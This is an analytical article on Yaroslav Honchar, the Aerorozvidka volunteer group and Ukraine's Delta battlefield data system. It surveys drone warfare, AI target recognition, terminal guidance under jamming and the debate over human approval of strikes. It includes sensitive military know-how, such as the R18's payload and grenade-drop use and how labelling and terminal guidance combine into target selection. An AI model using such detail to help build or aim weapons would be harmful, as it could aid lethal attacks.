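# Yaroslav Honchar's views on AI, autonomy and the future of drone warfare

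## Honchar, Aerorozvidka and the Delta data system

Yaroslav Honchar is a Ukrainian lieutenant colonel who co-founded and now leads Aerorozvidka ("aerial reconnaissance"), a volunteer group that has made drones and battlefield software for Ukraine's forces since 2014. Its best-known work is Delta, a program that puts drone video, radio intercepts, satellite images and soldiers' reports on one shared map. The Ministry of Defence has since taken over Delta, and nearly the whole Ukrainian military uses it. In public, Honchar speaks mostly about sharing information in this way and what an army has to change before it can benefit. He has said far less about autonomous weapons. Delta is still the natural place to start in understanding his views on AI in war, because Ukraine's target-finding software works on the video that Delta gathers.

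Honchar served in the armed forces before becoming an IT marketing consultant. In the Wall Street Journal report *The Ragtag Army That Won the Battle of Kyiv and Saved Ukraine*, Marson (2022) describes him as a former IT entrepreneur who used technology to make foreign pharmaceutical businesses more efficient. Honchar returned to active duty after Russia's first invasion in 2014 and has led Aerorozvidka since 2023.

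Accounts of the founding differ slightly. Marson credits Honchar and an investment banker friend, who wanted to give a battered army a view from above. They and fellow enthusiasts toured the front with pictures of enemy positions, wearing badges that only looked official. *Враг на ладони. Как цифровизация и ИИ изменили войну в Украине* (Легалов and Барышников, 2026), a Russian-language report for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, names the banker as Volodymyr Kochetkov and adds another founder, Natan Khazin. All of them had been involved in the Euromaidan protests. Kochetkov died in the fighting in 2015. That year, while helping the defenders of Donetsk airport, the group lost all its drones to Russian electronic warfare, which jams or deceives radio links and satellite navigation.

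Some of the volunteers then joined the army as a regular unit and worked on drones and software, including Delta. The Ministry of Defence closed the unit in 2020, amid some scandal, and its veterans registered Aerorozvidka as a non-governmental organisation. The following year the ministry revived part of the unit, which grew into the innovation centre that develops Delta today.

The group's own drone is the R18, an eight-rotor aircraft built from off-the-shelf and custom-made parts. It has a range of about five kilometres, can fly for about 40 minutes and carries five kilograms. Aerorozvidka originally intended it to carry medicine and food. A thermal camera lets it work at night, and a 3D-printed attachment lets it drop Soviet-era anti-tank grenades. Honchar's crew destroyed its first tank this way during the battle for Kyiv in February 2022. Aerorozvidka now lists four areas of work: combat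 information systems, robotic systems, "knowledge management" (which includes a centre for studying robotic operations) and the spread of a NATO procedure for handling target information.

### From radio calls to a shared map

Aerorozvidka's volunteers hoped to use drones to aim artillery better than soldiers with binoculars could. Their early drones could find targets well enough, but Honchar told Méheut and Konovalova (2026), in the New York Times report *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon*, that each sighting had to reach the guns through a chain of radio calls. By the time anyone could fire, the target had often gone.

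An American who served with the Western mission supporting Ukraine's army has described, for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, how this kind of chain loses time. A sensor reports upward, an intelligence section checks the report, a headquarters ranks it against others, another cell picks a weapon, and the order travels back down. Each handover takes time and risks losing a detail, and the target vehicle can drive under trees in the meantime. This is the US Army's usual practice, so Honchar's complaint does not apply only to poor armies with old radios.

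By Honchar's account, Aerorozvidka's first version of Delta was a shared digital map on which users could pin targets. A unit could check the map to see what a drone had seen instead of waiting for a call. *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, supports this part of his account well. (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's long-delayed plan to connect the data of all its services.) The analysis dates the start of the work to 2016 and also names a digital map, for soldiers on the Donbas front, as the first product. The map is still in use as Delta Monitor, and the later applications were built around it.

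Honchar also says that NATO paid for the effort, in his view to steer Ukraine toward the alliance's own doctrine, which relies on forces coordinating quickly across the battlefield. The funding claim rests on his word, given about ten years after the events, but there is other evidence of NATO's involvement. The Japan Times (2022) describes the software as a joint development with the alliance, and Smithsonian Magazine, in an article from well before the 2022 invasion, quotes a US Army National Guard officer who was then advising a Ukrainian command-and-control programme under the name "Delta Center". NATO tested an early version in 2017 as part of a drive to break Ukrainian troops of the Russian habit of keeping information inside each unit, which fits the motive Honchar gives.

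Network-centric warfare is the idea that linking units through shared data gives them an advantage over a larger force. Honchar argues for it on Aerorozvidka's *Our mission* page, where he says, "A small Soviet army cannot defeat a large Soviet army." In other words, when two armies fight the same way, the larger one wins, and Ukraine's is the smaller. He calls network-centric principles the key to victory. Aerorozvidka itself adds that technology is not enough without established processes.

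Delta spread slowly, against resistance that Honchar attributes to the army's attachment to paper maps and radios. He used it himself in Kyiv in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion. The Japan Times reports that the military's headquarters deployed it only that summer, and describes it as barely tested in battle. These accounts can both be right if Delta had few early users. Sources also differ on when it was formally adopted. Легалов and Барышников say the armed forces adopted it in 2023, while CSIS gives August 2024 for the wider defence sector, which includes the border guards and the police. By the summer of 2025, according to Méheut and Konovalova, it had become the military's single battlefield management system.

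### How scattered reports become one target

Delta combines reports from many sensors and people into one picture of the battlefield, a process called data fusion. Its purpose is situational awareness, which means knowing where friendly and enemy forces are and what they are doing.

Delta collects information from drones, satellites, fixed cameras, other sensors and reconnaissance troops. In 2022, civilian officials and vetted bystanders could also contribute. Nearly three years into the full-scale war, CSIS reported that military users were adding information on more than 600,000 enemy objects a month. Each object on the map has a classification, a picture and a note of its source, so users who doubt a report can contact whoever made it.

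Then somebody has to compare the reports. Two units may have seen the same gun from different sides, in which case the map should show one gun. Other sightings may mean nothing until someone combines them. Soldiers of the First Separate Assault Regiment told Méheut and Konovalova that Delta had once combined such sightings and exposed a hidden Russian artillery crew. Much of this work happens in situational awareness centres, which CSIS counts in eight cities along the front.

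No army can strike everything it sees when it sees 600,000 objects a month, or about 20,000 a day, so it must then rank them. The next step is to distribute the targets, where the improvement over the radio chain is clearest. All authorised users see the same object on the same map, and when one of them updates it the others see the change, so nobody has to retype the grid reference. Легалов and Барышников explain that a module called Target Hub divides targets among neighbouring units, which helps them avoid needlessly hitting the same one twice.

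With so many drones in the air, crews can jam their own side, compete for radio frequencies or send drones over the same field. To avoid this, they book flights in Mission Control, a spreadsheet-like application where they enter the time, place and type of mission. CSIS put the number of missions at around 106,000 a month.

The last step is recording the result. An officer demonstrated this to Méheut and Konovalova by clicking on a red diamond that marked a Russian howitzer, which opened a tab with the date of the first sighting, the number of attacks so far and the units that had made them. This shows the next crew whether the howitzer is already wrecked and which methods have failed against it. Delta never deletes data, so later units can still read the history. The reporters note that American troops in Afghanistan often repeated their predecessors' mistakes because they did not receive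 such records.

Delta's main effect has been to shorten what soldiers call the kill chain, the steps from spotting a target to striking it. It has done this chiefly by removing the need for people to repeat information between steps.

Delta keeps its data in the cloud, on servers abroad that Russian missiles cannot reach, but a unit without internet cannot access it. Starlink, the satellite internet service, mostly solves this problem. Rob Lee, an American military analyst whom Легалов and Барышников interviewed, thinks Ukraine would be considerably worse off without it. Lee also notes that even junior commanders can use Delta, with some limits, whereas the US Army restricts comparable information to fewer people for fear of leaks. He thinks accepting that risk in exchange for wider access has suited Ukraine.

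### One soldier on a tree line

Méheut and Konovalova watched the whole process from an underground command post of the First Separate Assault Regiment, on the eastern front. Software drew coloured frames over live drone video on the screens: green for Russian equipment, blue for Ukrainian forces, and orange where the two were hard to tell apart. One frame flashed red, marking a Russian soldier running along a line of trees.

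A duty officer entered the soldier's coordinates into a computer. Delta displayed them as a diamond-shaped marker on the digital map, visible to every unit nearby. Within minutes three attack drones were closing in, and the first missed. The duty officer then sent the location and a video of the strike to drone teams from two other units so they could try. The reporters do not say whether the soldier survived.

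The miss shows the difference most clearly. In the radio system Honchar remembers, someone would have had to tell a second unit where the target had been, which way it was heading and what had gone wrong. Here the other teams already had the marker on their maps and could see the rest on video, so it no longer mattered much which team's drone had found the man or missed him.

Much of this was still manual. The software framed the soldier and showed everyone the marker at once, but people typed the coordinates and decided which teams should get the video. Méheut and Konovalova do not report who ordered the launch. Voice radio also remains in use. The regiment's commander recalls the long exchanges of earlier years and says he can now open the map to see who is where, but an officer in the same bunker was wearing three headsets to coordinate units on the ground.

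### The people around the software

Ranking and checking information are jobs for trained people, and Aerorozvidka now puts much of its effort into this area. It promotes a NATO procedure called ISTAR (intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance). Aerorozvidka's *The Key to Our Victory is Implementing Network-Centric Warfare Principles* defines ISTAR as the collection, initial processing, cross-referencing and ranking of information, followed by its rapid delivery to whoever needs it. Delta supports these steps, and ISTAR determines who carries them out.

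The basic element is the ISTAR point, a post within a military headquarters that receives and processes reports. It sends its output first to the units that can use it immediately, such as frontline troops, artillery or analysts. The commander and staff also receive it for planning. Urgent information goes straight to its users, whereas in the older chain sensor reports waited their turn at headquarters before reaching the artillery.

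By its own count, Aerorozvidka has helped to set up about 300 of these points at different levels of command, along with six larger ISTAR centres that serve the higher formations. It supports nine mobile teams that continue to introduce the procedure in the forces. More than 450 soldiers have trained as ISTAR officers for brigades and battalions, learning the process along with the tools Delta Monitor, Mission Control and Tower. These figures measure how far the procedure has spread but not how well a given brigade follows it, and the organisation publishes no comparison between brigades with and without ISTAR officers.

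Aerorozvidka says it also helped the armed forces structure their requests to the ministry's developers for Mission Control. So the group stayed involved in Delta after the ministry took it over, though more as an intermediary between soldiers and engineers than as the builder.

### Honchar's interviews

Honchar's own words come from a handful of interviews and one briefing, and the early ones are nearly all about the battle for Kyiv. On 28 March 2022, the Guardian reported on the drone operators who had halted the Russian convoy outside the city. The Ukrainian news site Glavcom published an interview on 16 April in which Honchar explained how Ukrainians had stopped the advance. Marson published the story of the R18 crew and its first tank on 20 September.

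At a briefing in Odesa on 17 August 2023, Honchar turned to NATO standards, the uneven training of drone operators and the roughly 70 types of drone the army then had (Media Center Ukraine, *Combat experience of Ukrainian UAV operators can be useful for NATO*, 2023). The New York Times published the account of Delta's origins on 26 August 2026. The statement about small and large Soviet armies is undated, but Легалов and Барышников quoted it on 30 June 2026.

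NV's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* summarised the New York Times report for Ukrainian readers on the day it appeared, and The Star's *How software is reshaping war* (2026) reprinted it in Malaysia in September. Neither includes a new interview with Honchar. In the original, Méheut and Konovalova paraphrase him throughout, so English readers get his account of the radio chain, the first map and NATO's money in the reporters' words.

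## Target recognition, jamming and human control of strikes

Honchar has no known public statements on machine recognition of targets, drones that keep working under jamming, or who should decide to strike. He may have discussed these subjects, since at least one of his long interviews is available in full only as a video. The closest he has come in print is a March 2022 remark about tanks.

DroneXL's *Ukrainian drone unit Aerorozvidka eager to strike at night* (2022), which cites The Times, quotes Honchar on why his crews flew after dark. "We strike at night, when Russians sleep," he said. At nightfall the Russians hid their tanks in village streets, because they knew Ukrainian artillery could not risk hitting civilians. Honchar's reason for using drones was that they could still attack the tanks there, and it did not involve software.

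His later interviews are mostly about supply. On Ukrainian Radio at the end of 2024, he counted about 140 domestic drone models and complained that the country makes too little explosive, according to dev.ua's *The state can purchase up to 140 models of various drones* (2024). In a July 2025 interview, summarised in Militarnyi's *Aerorozvidka Co-founder*, he discussed the strike drones Ukraine had used that May. A second summary, dev.ua's *In May, 400 different unique types of drones were used*, adds his view that no Ukrainian maker yet matched the Chinese Mavic in size, optics, flight, software and radio all at once. He also said that interceptor drones were already keeping Russian reconnaissance aircraft out of some areas. Neither summary mentions him discussing whether any of these drones should steer themselves or pick targets. In 2026 he spoke to Méheut and Konovalova about Delta's history,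 and their material on AI comes from other people.

Aerorozvidka's website does not show what Honchar thinks about autonomous weapons. It lists "robotization" among the group's activities and mentions "unit autonomy", but that phrase refers to military units rather than weapons. The group's products do not show his opinion either, since someone who builds drones and mapping software could hold any view about weapons that fire by themselves.

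### Four functions of an "AI drone"

The phrase "AI drone" covers at least four functions, and much of the confusion about autonomous weapons comes from running them together.

- Automatic target recognition is software that finds objects in a camera image and sorts them into classes, such as tank or soldier. It produces a label, which may be wrong.
- Navigation without satellite signals lets a drone work out its position by other means, for instance by comparing the ground below with stored images. The software needs no information about targets to do this.
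- Terminal guidance steers a drone over the last stretch to an object that a person has already picked.
- Target choice means that software settles which object to attack, and no person picks it.

Software takes over the decision to attack only when it chooses the target. A drone could recognise vehicles, navigate without satellites and steer itself into a truck that a pilot had selected.

However, the step from one of these functions to another can be small. If a drone can already label trucks and steer into one, adding a rule such as "attack the first truck you find" would make it select its own targets. How well it selects them would then depend mainly on how reliable the labels are.

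### Recognition and planning inside Delta

Ukraine's best-documented use of target recognition is in command posts. Delta's video module, Vezha, collects live drone broadcasts and analyses them with AI, Легалов and Барышников explain. The military trains its detection tools on millions of hours of drone footage, according to Méheut and Konovalova. On the assault regiment's screens, coloured frames mark detected targets, with orange for uncertain cases that the officer needs to examine more closely.

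At a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025, Ukrainian drone units using Delta decimated alliance formations in simulated attacks. A Ukrainian officer with the call sign Crow recalled vehicles appearing on the interface continuously, each one click from destruction, and said AI had helped to find them so fast. A person still had to click, but when targets arrive in a steady stream, that person has less time to consider each one and can start approving them out of habit.

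The newest tool, SPECTR, is essentially a chatbot that connects to Delta and other military software and answers questions. The defence ministry's AI centre developed it, and as of August 2026 commanders were soon to begin testing it for planning attacks. Although SPECTR does not steer weapons, it could influence who gets hit, because a commander who receives an incomplete answer about an area may plan the wrong attack.

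Danylo Tsvok, who heads the centre, argues for all this on the grounds that the side that decides faster will have the advantage. Delta has already saved a lot of time without removing anyone's approval. A battalion chief of staff in the Khartiia Corps told Méheut and Konovalova that the time between a report of an enemy position and the first artillery round has fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five. If a person's approval takes half a minute of that, removing it would save between a tenth and a sixth of the remaining time, much less than Delta saved by sharing the data. Half a minute matters more against a fast-moving target.

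### Why jamming creates demand for autonomy

The pilot of a typical small attack drone sees through its camera and steers it over a radio link, and the drone may also use satellite signals to find its position. Electronic warfare can disrupt both kinds of signal, as Aerorozvidka learned at Donetsk airport.

The loss of satellite signals matters most on long flights. Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic warfare specialist who advises the Ukrainian government, expects jamming to cover all of Russia sooner or later. In an interview reported by Gwara Media (2026), he said Ukraine's long-range drones will then need another way to find their targets. This requires better navigation, because a planner can choose a fuel depot on a map days before the launch and the drone only has to reach it.

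Losing the radio link is worst near the end of a flight, when a few seconds without a picture can mean a miss. Terminal guidance steers the drone during those seconds. Tsvok told LB.ua (2026) in June that this was one of the most prominent uses of AI on the market, because it lets crews hit targets despite electronic warfare. Here too, a person can choose the target first, while the picture is still clear.

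Drones can also resist jamming without AI. Some Ukrainian drones trail a fibre-optic cable that carries video and commands instead of radio, so the pilot stays in control throughout the flight. Demand for drones that resist jamming is therefore not the same as demand for drones that choose whom to attack.

The pressure to let drones choose their own targets is stronger when the link fails before anybody has seen a target, or when flying the drone puts the pilot in danger. Mykhailo Fedorov, now Ukraine's defence minister, stressed the danger to pilots in July 2025, when he was minister of digital transformation. Russia had reportedly formed a unit called Rubicon to hunt drone operators. Fedorov told RBC-Ukraine (2025) that he wanted operators to be able to fly battlefield drones from any city in the country, with autonomy to come later. Remote piloting keeps a human pilot but depends on a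 good connection, so jamming threatens it directly.

### The evidence on drones without pilots

By late 2024, Ukraine was already using dozens of domestically made AI systems that let drones reach their targets without a pilot. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a Reuters report from 31 October 2024, adds that early tests found these drones far more likely to hit, though only a small part of the fleet had the technology. The improvement is plausible because the software takes over when jamming does the most harm. The test results are evidence for terminal guidance, but they are little evidence of how well software would choose targets.

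Two assessments from 2025 largely agree on the limits of drone autonomy. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found considerable progress in partial autonomy, especially in the air, but described fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration. Ukrainian systems typically did not find, select and engage targets by themselves, and human oversight remained critical in decisions to attack. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* was more sceptical. It reported in June that drones with machine vision could home in on a target after losing their signal but could not distinguish between targets independently. If so, the weak point was recognition, which made these drones poorly suited to choosing their own targets.

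Forecasts at the time varied. Fedorov thought in July 2025 that fully autonomous drones might be years away. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* called full autonomy "well out of reach" because of hardware limits. Robert Brovdi, who now commands Ukraine's unmanned forces, made a much bolder forecast. In an interview covered in The Decoder's *Ukrainian drones could fly autonomously within six months, says drone unit commander*, he described work on hundreds of AI systems that would decide where to fly, how to hit a target and who was friend or foe.

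Counts like these need some care. Figures Honchar gave in 2025 help show why, although he was not talking about AI. He told Militarnyi that Ukraine had used 400 types of strike drone in May, but that about half of them had made fewer than ten strikes each. The top 20 per cent did 70 per cent of the work. Many systems can therefore be in development or on trial while only a few matter at the front.

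Reports from autumn 2026 suggest that operators may have less control over strikes than before. In October, Kuzakov and Martyshchenko (2026) wrote about AI at the front for the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, under the headline "Found it, hit it. Now without an operator" (in Ukrainian). According to the enthusiastic quotation that introduces the article, the user may not even see the target, while the AI sees it from a kilometre away and guides the drone with a little square. This describes recognition and terminal guidance at a longer range than a person can see on a small screen. It is also a harder case for human control than the 2024 systems, because a person who cannot see the object has only the square to approve. However, "without an operator" can mean that nobody steers the drone or that nobody chooses the target, and it is not clear from the phrase alone which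 is meant.

The evidence that drones choose their own targets is stronger on the Russian side. In CSIS's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar*, Bondar, a CSIS researcher and former adviser to the Ukrainian government, discusses her conclusion that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat. Beskrestnov said in September 2026 that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in AI-driven drones. Gwara Media gives the example of the V2U, a Russian drone that attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv that May. Those attacks alone do not prove that the drones chose their targets, because petrol stations do not move and a planner could have picked them in advance. Beskrestnov also thinks it is only a matter of time before Russia's long-range Shahed drones use neural networks to identify targets.

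### When the link fails after the choice

Discussions of human control usually distinguish two arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each strike. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it.

In Resilience Media's *Face to Face with Mykhailo Fedorov*, published in October 2025, Fedorov described software that still leads the drone to its target "when we have no connection". If a pilot selects a truck, terminal guidance takes over, and jamming cuts the link eight seconds before impact, there was a human in the loop because a person approved the strike, but nobody can call it off during those eight seconds.

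Artillery has the same limitation, since no gunner can recall a shell. But a shell flies to a place, while the drone follows an image. If the truck passes behind a barn and a bus comes out on the other side, the software may follow the bus, even though no one decided to attack it, and no one can intervene. The pilot's approval is valuable when it covers eight seconds over an open field, but much less so when it covers twenty minutes over a town.

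On-the-loop supervision works less well, because a supervisor can stop a drone only over a working link, and the autonomy is meant for conditions in which jamming cuts that link. Under heavy jamming, people therefore have to exercise control before the link fails, by choosing the target and limiting where and for how long the drone may continue. Fedorov named "automated missions" as the next step. How much control these leave to people would depend on whether a mission is assigned a particular target or only a type of target.

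### A Ukrainian soldier marked as Russian

Bondar described the other hard case in an interview with Nover, in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. Software had classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian, though nobody died. Bondar used the case to explain that a human gives final confirmation more for safety than for ethical reasons, because the software might otherwise kill soldiers on its own side.

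That reason is practical and depends on the error rate. Users were adding about 600,000 enemy objects a month to Delta. If software had classified all of them with a hypothetical error rate of one per cent, it would have mislabelled 6,000 a month, and even a much lower rate would leave many errors. But if the software one day makes fewer mistakes than tired officers do, the safety argument will start to favour the software. That improvement would not persuade someone who objects on principle to a machine deciding to kill a person.

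A human check also needs to draw on information the software lacks. An officer who can see on Delta's map that a Ukrainian patrol is in those trees can overrule the software's red frame, but one who sees only the same blurred picture will probably approve the software's mistake. Good data on where friendly troops are may do as much to prevent such mistakes as requiring human approval.

### The arguments over delegation

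Fedorov makes the most ambitious Ukrainian case for autonomous weapons. In remarks from May 2026 that Легалов and Барышников quote, he said that only such weapons could give the world security, called them "the new nuclear weapon" and predicted that countries with them would be protected. He has also offered allies access to Ukraine's combat data to train their models, in return for faster development of autonomous systems. He has good practical reasons for wanting these weapons, since jamming is constant and Russia hunts Ukraine's pilots. The nuclear comparison is weaker. Few states have nuclear weapons, which deter in large part because they are expensive and destructive, while drones are cheap and Russia is developing the same technology. He also doesn't specify in these remarks whether an autonomous weapon should attack people whom no one has approved as targets.

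Automatic strikes are easier to defend when the targets are limited to drones. *The commander of the ACHILLES unmanned systems regiment called the automatic detection* (dev.ua, 2026) reports that Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands the Achilles drone regiment, called the automatic detection and destruction of drones a "promising direction". There is little time to stop an incoming drone, and a wrong classification would usually lead to the loss of a machine, not a person. Bondar's misidentified soldier is therefore a weak objection to such a system, provided it cannot attack people.

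The main argument for having a person approve each strike is the safety reason that Bondar gives. Brovdi raised a broader alarm in September 2026, when he warned that humanity was gradually losing control of AI in combat and called autonomous drones a "plague of the third millennium", according to 24 Kanal (2026), a Ukrainian news outlet. His warning carries some weight because he is a commander who had earlier promoted the technology and predicted its rapid arrival. But the warning was about where the technology is heading, and in it he did not explicitly call for a person to approve every strike.

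Honchar's remarks are compatible with both sides. In his remark about tanks in villages, he treats the danger to civilians as a real limit on artillery, so supporters of human approval could cite it. Fedorov could equally cite it as an argument for more precise weapons. Aerorozvidka, as an organisation, calls the life of a soldier "the highest value", which also fits both positions because autonomous drones can keep pilots away from the front, and a human check can stop those drones from attacking Ukrainian troops.

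## How Honchar expects armies to change

Honchar expects speed to decide wars and thinks armies must retrain their people and rewrite their procedures to become faster. He explained this most fully in the Wilson Center's *What Wedding Drones over Ukraine Can Tell Us about the War*, an article about the small drones that Ukrainians buy for the front. The article is undated but probably dates from autumn 2023, since it mentions a missile strike on Chernihiv on 19 August.

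"The war of the third millennium looks like the war we are waging," Honchar said in that interview. If he meant that other wars will resemble this one, nobody can fully check the forecast until there is another large war. He also said that the world was on the verge of a new epoch and entering the information age, which is too vague to test. "Whoever is faster wins," he added, saying the difference came down to minutes. That is more a general rule than a forecast, but it is the easiest of his statements to check because armies can time their strikes. He gave no dates or figures for any of these statements.

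The Carnegie Endowment (2026) applies a stricter standard to claims of a new epoch. Military historians have reserved the word "revolution" for moments when new technology combined with new doctrine and forced states to reorganise their armies, as firearms did in early modern Europe. By that standard, buying a million drones would not in itself be a revolution.

Honchar told the Wilson Center that he thinks of a triangle of people, technology and processes, and that talking about technology alone is "meaningless". A good drone is no use to an untrained crew, and crews that nobody coordinates will end up hitting their own side. He also wants armies to measure the time, money and resources they spend and to improve on those figures. These recommendations could be right even if his forecasts turn out wrong.

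### How a smaller army could win

Honchar's argument begins with a friend who was trapped in Luhansk in 2014. The friend happened to have a drone, flew it ahead to look for ambushes and led a whole unit to safety, then came back saying that the army was blind. Honchar later told Méheut and Konovalova that Delta had shown how a sharper view of the battlefield could help defeat a much larger force.

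In a made-up example, an army of 1,000 holds ten positions with 100 soldiers each, and its opponent has 400. If the smaller army knows which position is short of fuel and ammunition, it can send 300 soldiers there and outnumber the defenders three to one. The plan fails if the larger army sees the 300 coming and sends help in time, so success depends on how much more one side can see than the other.

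### The battle for Kyiv

Honchar's main evidence is the battle for Kyiv, which the Modern War Institute dates from 24 February to 2 April 2022. Rice (2022) recalls in *The Untold Story of the Battle for Kyiv* that Vladimir Putin, experts testifying to the US Senate and most of the West expected Kyiv to fall within days.

On the first day of Russia's invasion, a large Russian column came south from Belarus along the western side of the Dnipro, and Ukrainian units met it near Hostomel, just outside Kyiv. Aerorozvidka's R18 drones flew their first mission of the invasion against the airfield there, according to a post by the group, summarised by DroneDJ (2022).

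Honchar worked at a headquarters inside the nearly encircled city, where his job was to find weak points in the Russian advance. He used Delta to turn the many incoming reports, some from civilians who had seen tanks pass their houses, into a live picture of Russian positions. Within days, Méheut and Konovalova write, Ukrainian assault troops were attacking the weak points and forcing the Russians to pull back.

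Meanwhile, Ukrainian units with Aerorozvidka's drones attacked the column from the direction of Malyn, to the west. After the first hits, the Russians split the column into groups of five to ten vehicles, which made it less effective. Units under Honchar's command also destroyed forward depots and disrupted supplies.

The convoy, which had stretched for about 40 miles, had stalled by 10 March. In its headline, SOFREP's *Aerorozvidka* (2022), an article on an American military news site, credits the drone unit with stopping the convoy. But the text also says the Russians were believed to have run out of fuel, food and water and were probably short of drivers.

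The drones could not have destroyed a convoy of that size alone. Aerorozvidka had made about 50 R18s by the start of the invasion, and each could carry three grenades. All of them flying at once would have dropped about 150 grenades, or fewer than four per mile of convoy. They could do more damage by hitting supplies or blocking a road. Because the raids made the supply failures worse, those failures are only partly a rival explanation. It is hard to say how much of the shortage came from the raids and how much from Russian planning.

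Artillery is also only partly a rival explanation, because gunners need to know where to aim. An opinion article in the Ukrainian Post credits Ukrainian guns, the defence of Vasylkiv airfield and Russia's difficulty supplying troops who had been cut off. It also credits the Irpin River, whose marshy banks kept the Russians out of Kyiv. The river is a better alternative to Honchar's explanation, because a marsh stops tanks whether or not the defenders know where they are.

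General Oleksandr Syrskyi, who commanded Kyiv's defence, called the battle for the village of Moshchun its most critical moment (Romanenko, 2025, *Ukraine's commander-in-chief speaks about most critical moment of Kyiv's defence*). Better information may have helped there too, but soldiers still had to hold the village. The battle for Kyiv is good evidence that Delta helped a smaller force choose where to attack, but weaker evidence that Delta decided the outcome, particularly because the account of its role comes from one of its creators.

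Seth Cropsey, a former deputy undersecretary of the US Navy, argued in 2023 that Ukraine would need three times as many shells without reconnaissance drones, the Kyiv Post reported. If this rough estimate is right, the information drones provide would make up for a large Russian advantage in ammunition, though not for a shortage of infantry.

### Drones as ammunition

By mid-2022 Aerorozvidka was comparing drones to rifle cartridges, because crews used them routinely and lost them quickly. The group therefore prioritized low cost and easy mass production in its designs, hoping to outmatch the Russian drone force and save lives.

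As ammunition, the R18 was expensive. In September 2022, Aerorozvidka said its R18s had destroyed or disabled 30 BMP-2s, Russian infantry fighting vehicles that cost $1 million each, more than 20 times the price of the drone. At those prices, Ukraine could lose 20 R18s for every BMP-2, and the drones would still cost slightly less than the vehicle. DroneDJ called the group's figures impressive but unverifiable.

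Smaller drones fit the comparison better. The Wilson Center puts the price of a single-use drone that crews fly into a target at $500. A Forbes Ukraine analysis cited by the Kyiv Post found such drones up to 30 times more cost-effective than artillery at destroying armour. By Ukraine's count, drones accounted for 42 per cent of the tanks Russia lost in one week of September 2023.

The Atlantic Council's *The art of war is undergoing a technological revolution in Ukraine* argues that although each drone is cheap, armies need so many more of them that the total bill goes up. For example, the Mavic, a Chinese camera drone popular with Ukrainian crews, cost about $3,000 in 2023 and lasted about three days in intense fighting. At that rate, supplying one crew for a year would take about 120 drones and $365,000.

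Training can reduce that cost. Aerorozvidka told Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site, that how long a drone survives depends directly on how well its crew is trained. If better training doubles a drone's life, the army needs half as many. So the group's interest in cheap drones is consistent with Honchar's insistence on people and processes, even though comparing drones to cartridges makes it easy to forget the crew.

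### The "paper army" and unit A2724

Honchar criticises the army's bureaucracy as well as its slowness to adopt Delta. In a 2023 interview he described a "paper army", in which a soldier without an approved instruction on drones had few options. The Wilson Center reported that the state could not officially take drones into service because the defence ministry and parliament had not adopted a new doctrine. Even without that doctrine, Honchar said in the same interview, the ministry for digital transformation had formally approved about 80 types of drone and sent them to the troops.

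The history of Aerorozvidka's military unit, A2724, gives his complaint some support. Volunteers working inside two intelligence units formed it in December 2015 to introduce automated command systems, and it belonged to the communications and cybersecurity forces. The General Staff, the military's central planning body, initiated its closure in 2020. The army lost its dedicated unit for this work less than two years before the full-scale invasion.

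The revival in March 2021 also split up the unit. A group working on video surveillance went to the Joint Forces Command, the innovation centre separated by the end of the year, and the remaining staff moved to a military telecommunications institute. The new centre had barely become established when Russia invaded in February 2022.

This shows that adoption stalled, but not why. The General Staff may have disliked the new methods, as Honchar's account suggests, or had other reasons to close a unit that began as a group of volunteers. Honchar is not a neutral judge of the closure, because his own group created the unit. The unit's restoration within about a year also suggests that the Ukrainian state was divided over its work.

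Change came faster at the front. Lieutenant General Serhiy Naiev, then commander of the Joint Forces, said that every platoon commander was going into battle with a tablet, according to the Odessa Journal's *Lieutenant General Serhiy Naiev*. He believed the army's small units in combat had in effect moved to network-centric warfare. This is compatible with Honchar's complaint, since a platoon can start using a tablet long before a ministry rewrites its instructions. CSIS's *How and Why Ukraine's Military Is Going Digital* found a similar mix in procurement, where a centralised system inherited from the Soviet Union exists alongside start-ups and volunteer groups.

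Aerorozvidka now sends veterans to collect lessons from units in the field. They have carried out seven studies, on subjects including small attack drones and ground robots, according to Aerorozvidka's *Experience is not internalized if no changes occur*. As the title indicates, the group believes an army has learned from experience only once it does something differently.

### Whether speed has paid off

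The best figure for Honchar's rule about speed comes from the Khartiia Corps, where the wait for artillery fire has fallen from 20 minutes or more to as little as three. Honchar talks about minutes because a target can move far during the wait. A vehicle moving at 20 kilometres an hour covers nearly seven kilometres in 20 minutes, but only one in three minutes. If it can drive in any direction, the area where it might be is about 44 times smaller after three minutes than after 20.

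The figure comes from one officer's account of one corps, and better crews or more drones may also have saved time. Still, it fits other accounts. ICDS, an Estonian defence think tank, says Ukraine's network of drones lets it strike faster than an enemy that relies on mass. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* credits Ukraine's better defence partly to drones, but much more to the way the army now combines them with infantry and artillery, which supports Honchar's triangle. The analyst also says Russia's combat units are getting worse, so Ukraine's methods do not explain the whole improvement.

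The claim that "whoever is faster wins" is still too strong. Bondar, the CSIS researcher, told Méheut and Konovalova that a faster kill chain makes victory more likely, which fits the evidence better. By August 2026, Ukraine's drones had helped nearly stop Russian advances but had not won the war.

The 2025 NATO exercise in Estonia was a more lopsided test. The Ukrainian officer Crow described it as "like a carnival for us". The result suggests that NATO units were easy to find. But the strikes were simulated, and the Ukrainians brought years of combat experience as well as their Delta software, so it is impossible to tell from the exercise how much of the result was due to Delta and how much to the skill of the people using it.

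In May 2026, the US Army secretary, Daniel Driscoll, told a Senate committee that Delta was "absolutely incredible" and connected every drone, sensor and weapon in a single network. "Ours does not," he said of the American system. Легалов and Барышников note that Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, reposted a clip of his remarks. Driscoll exaggerated a little, because a unit without internet cannot use Delta. His admission is still useful evidence, because army secretaries do not often tell legislators that a much poorer country has better software.

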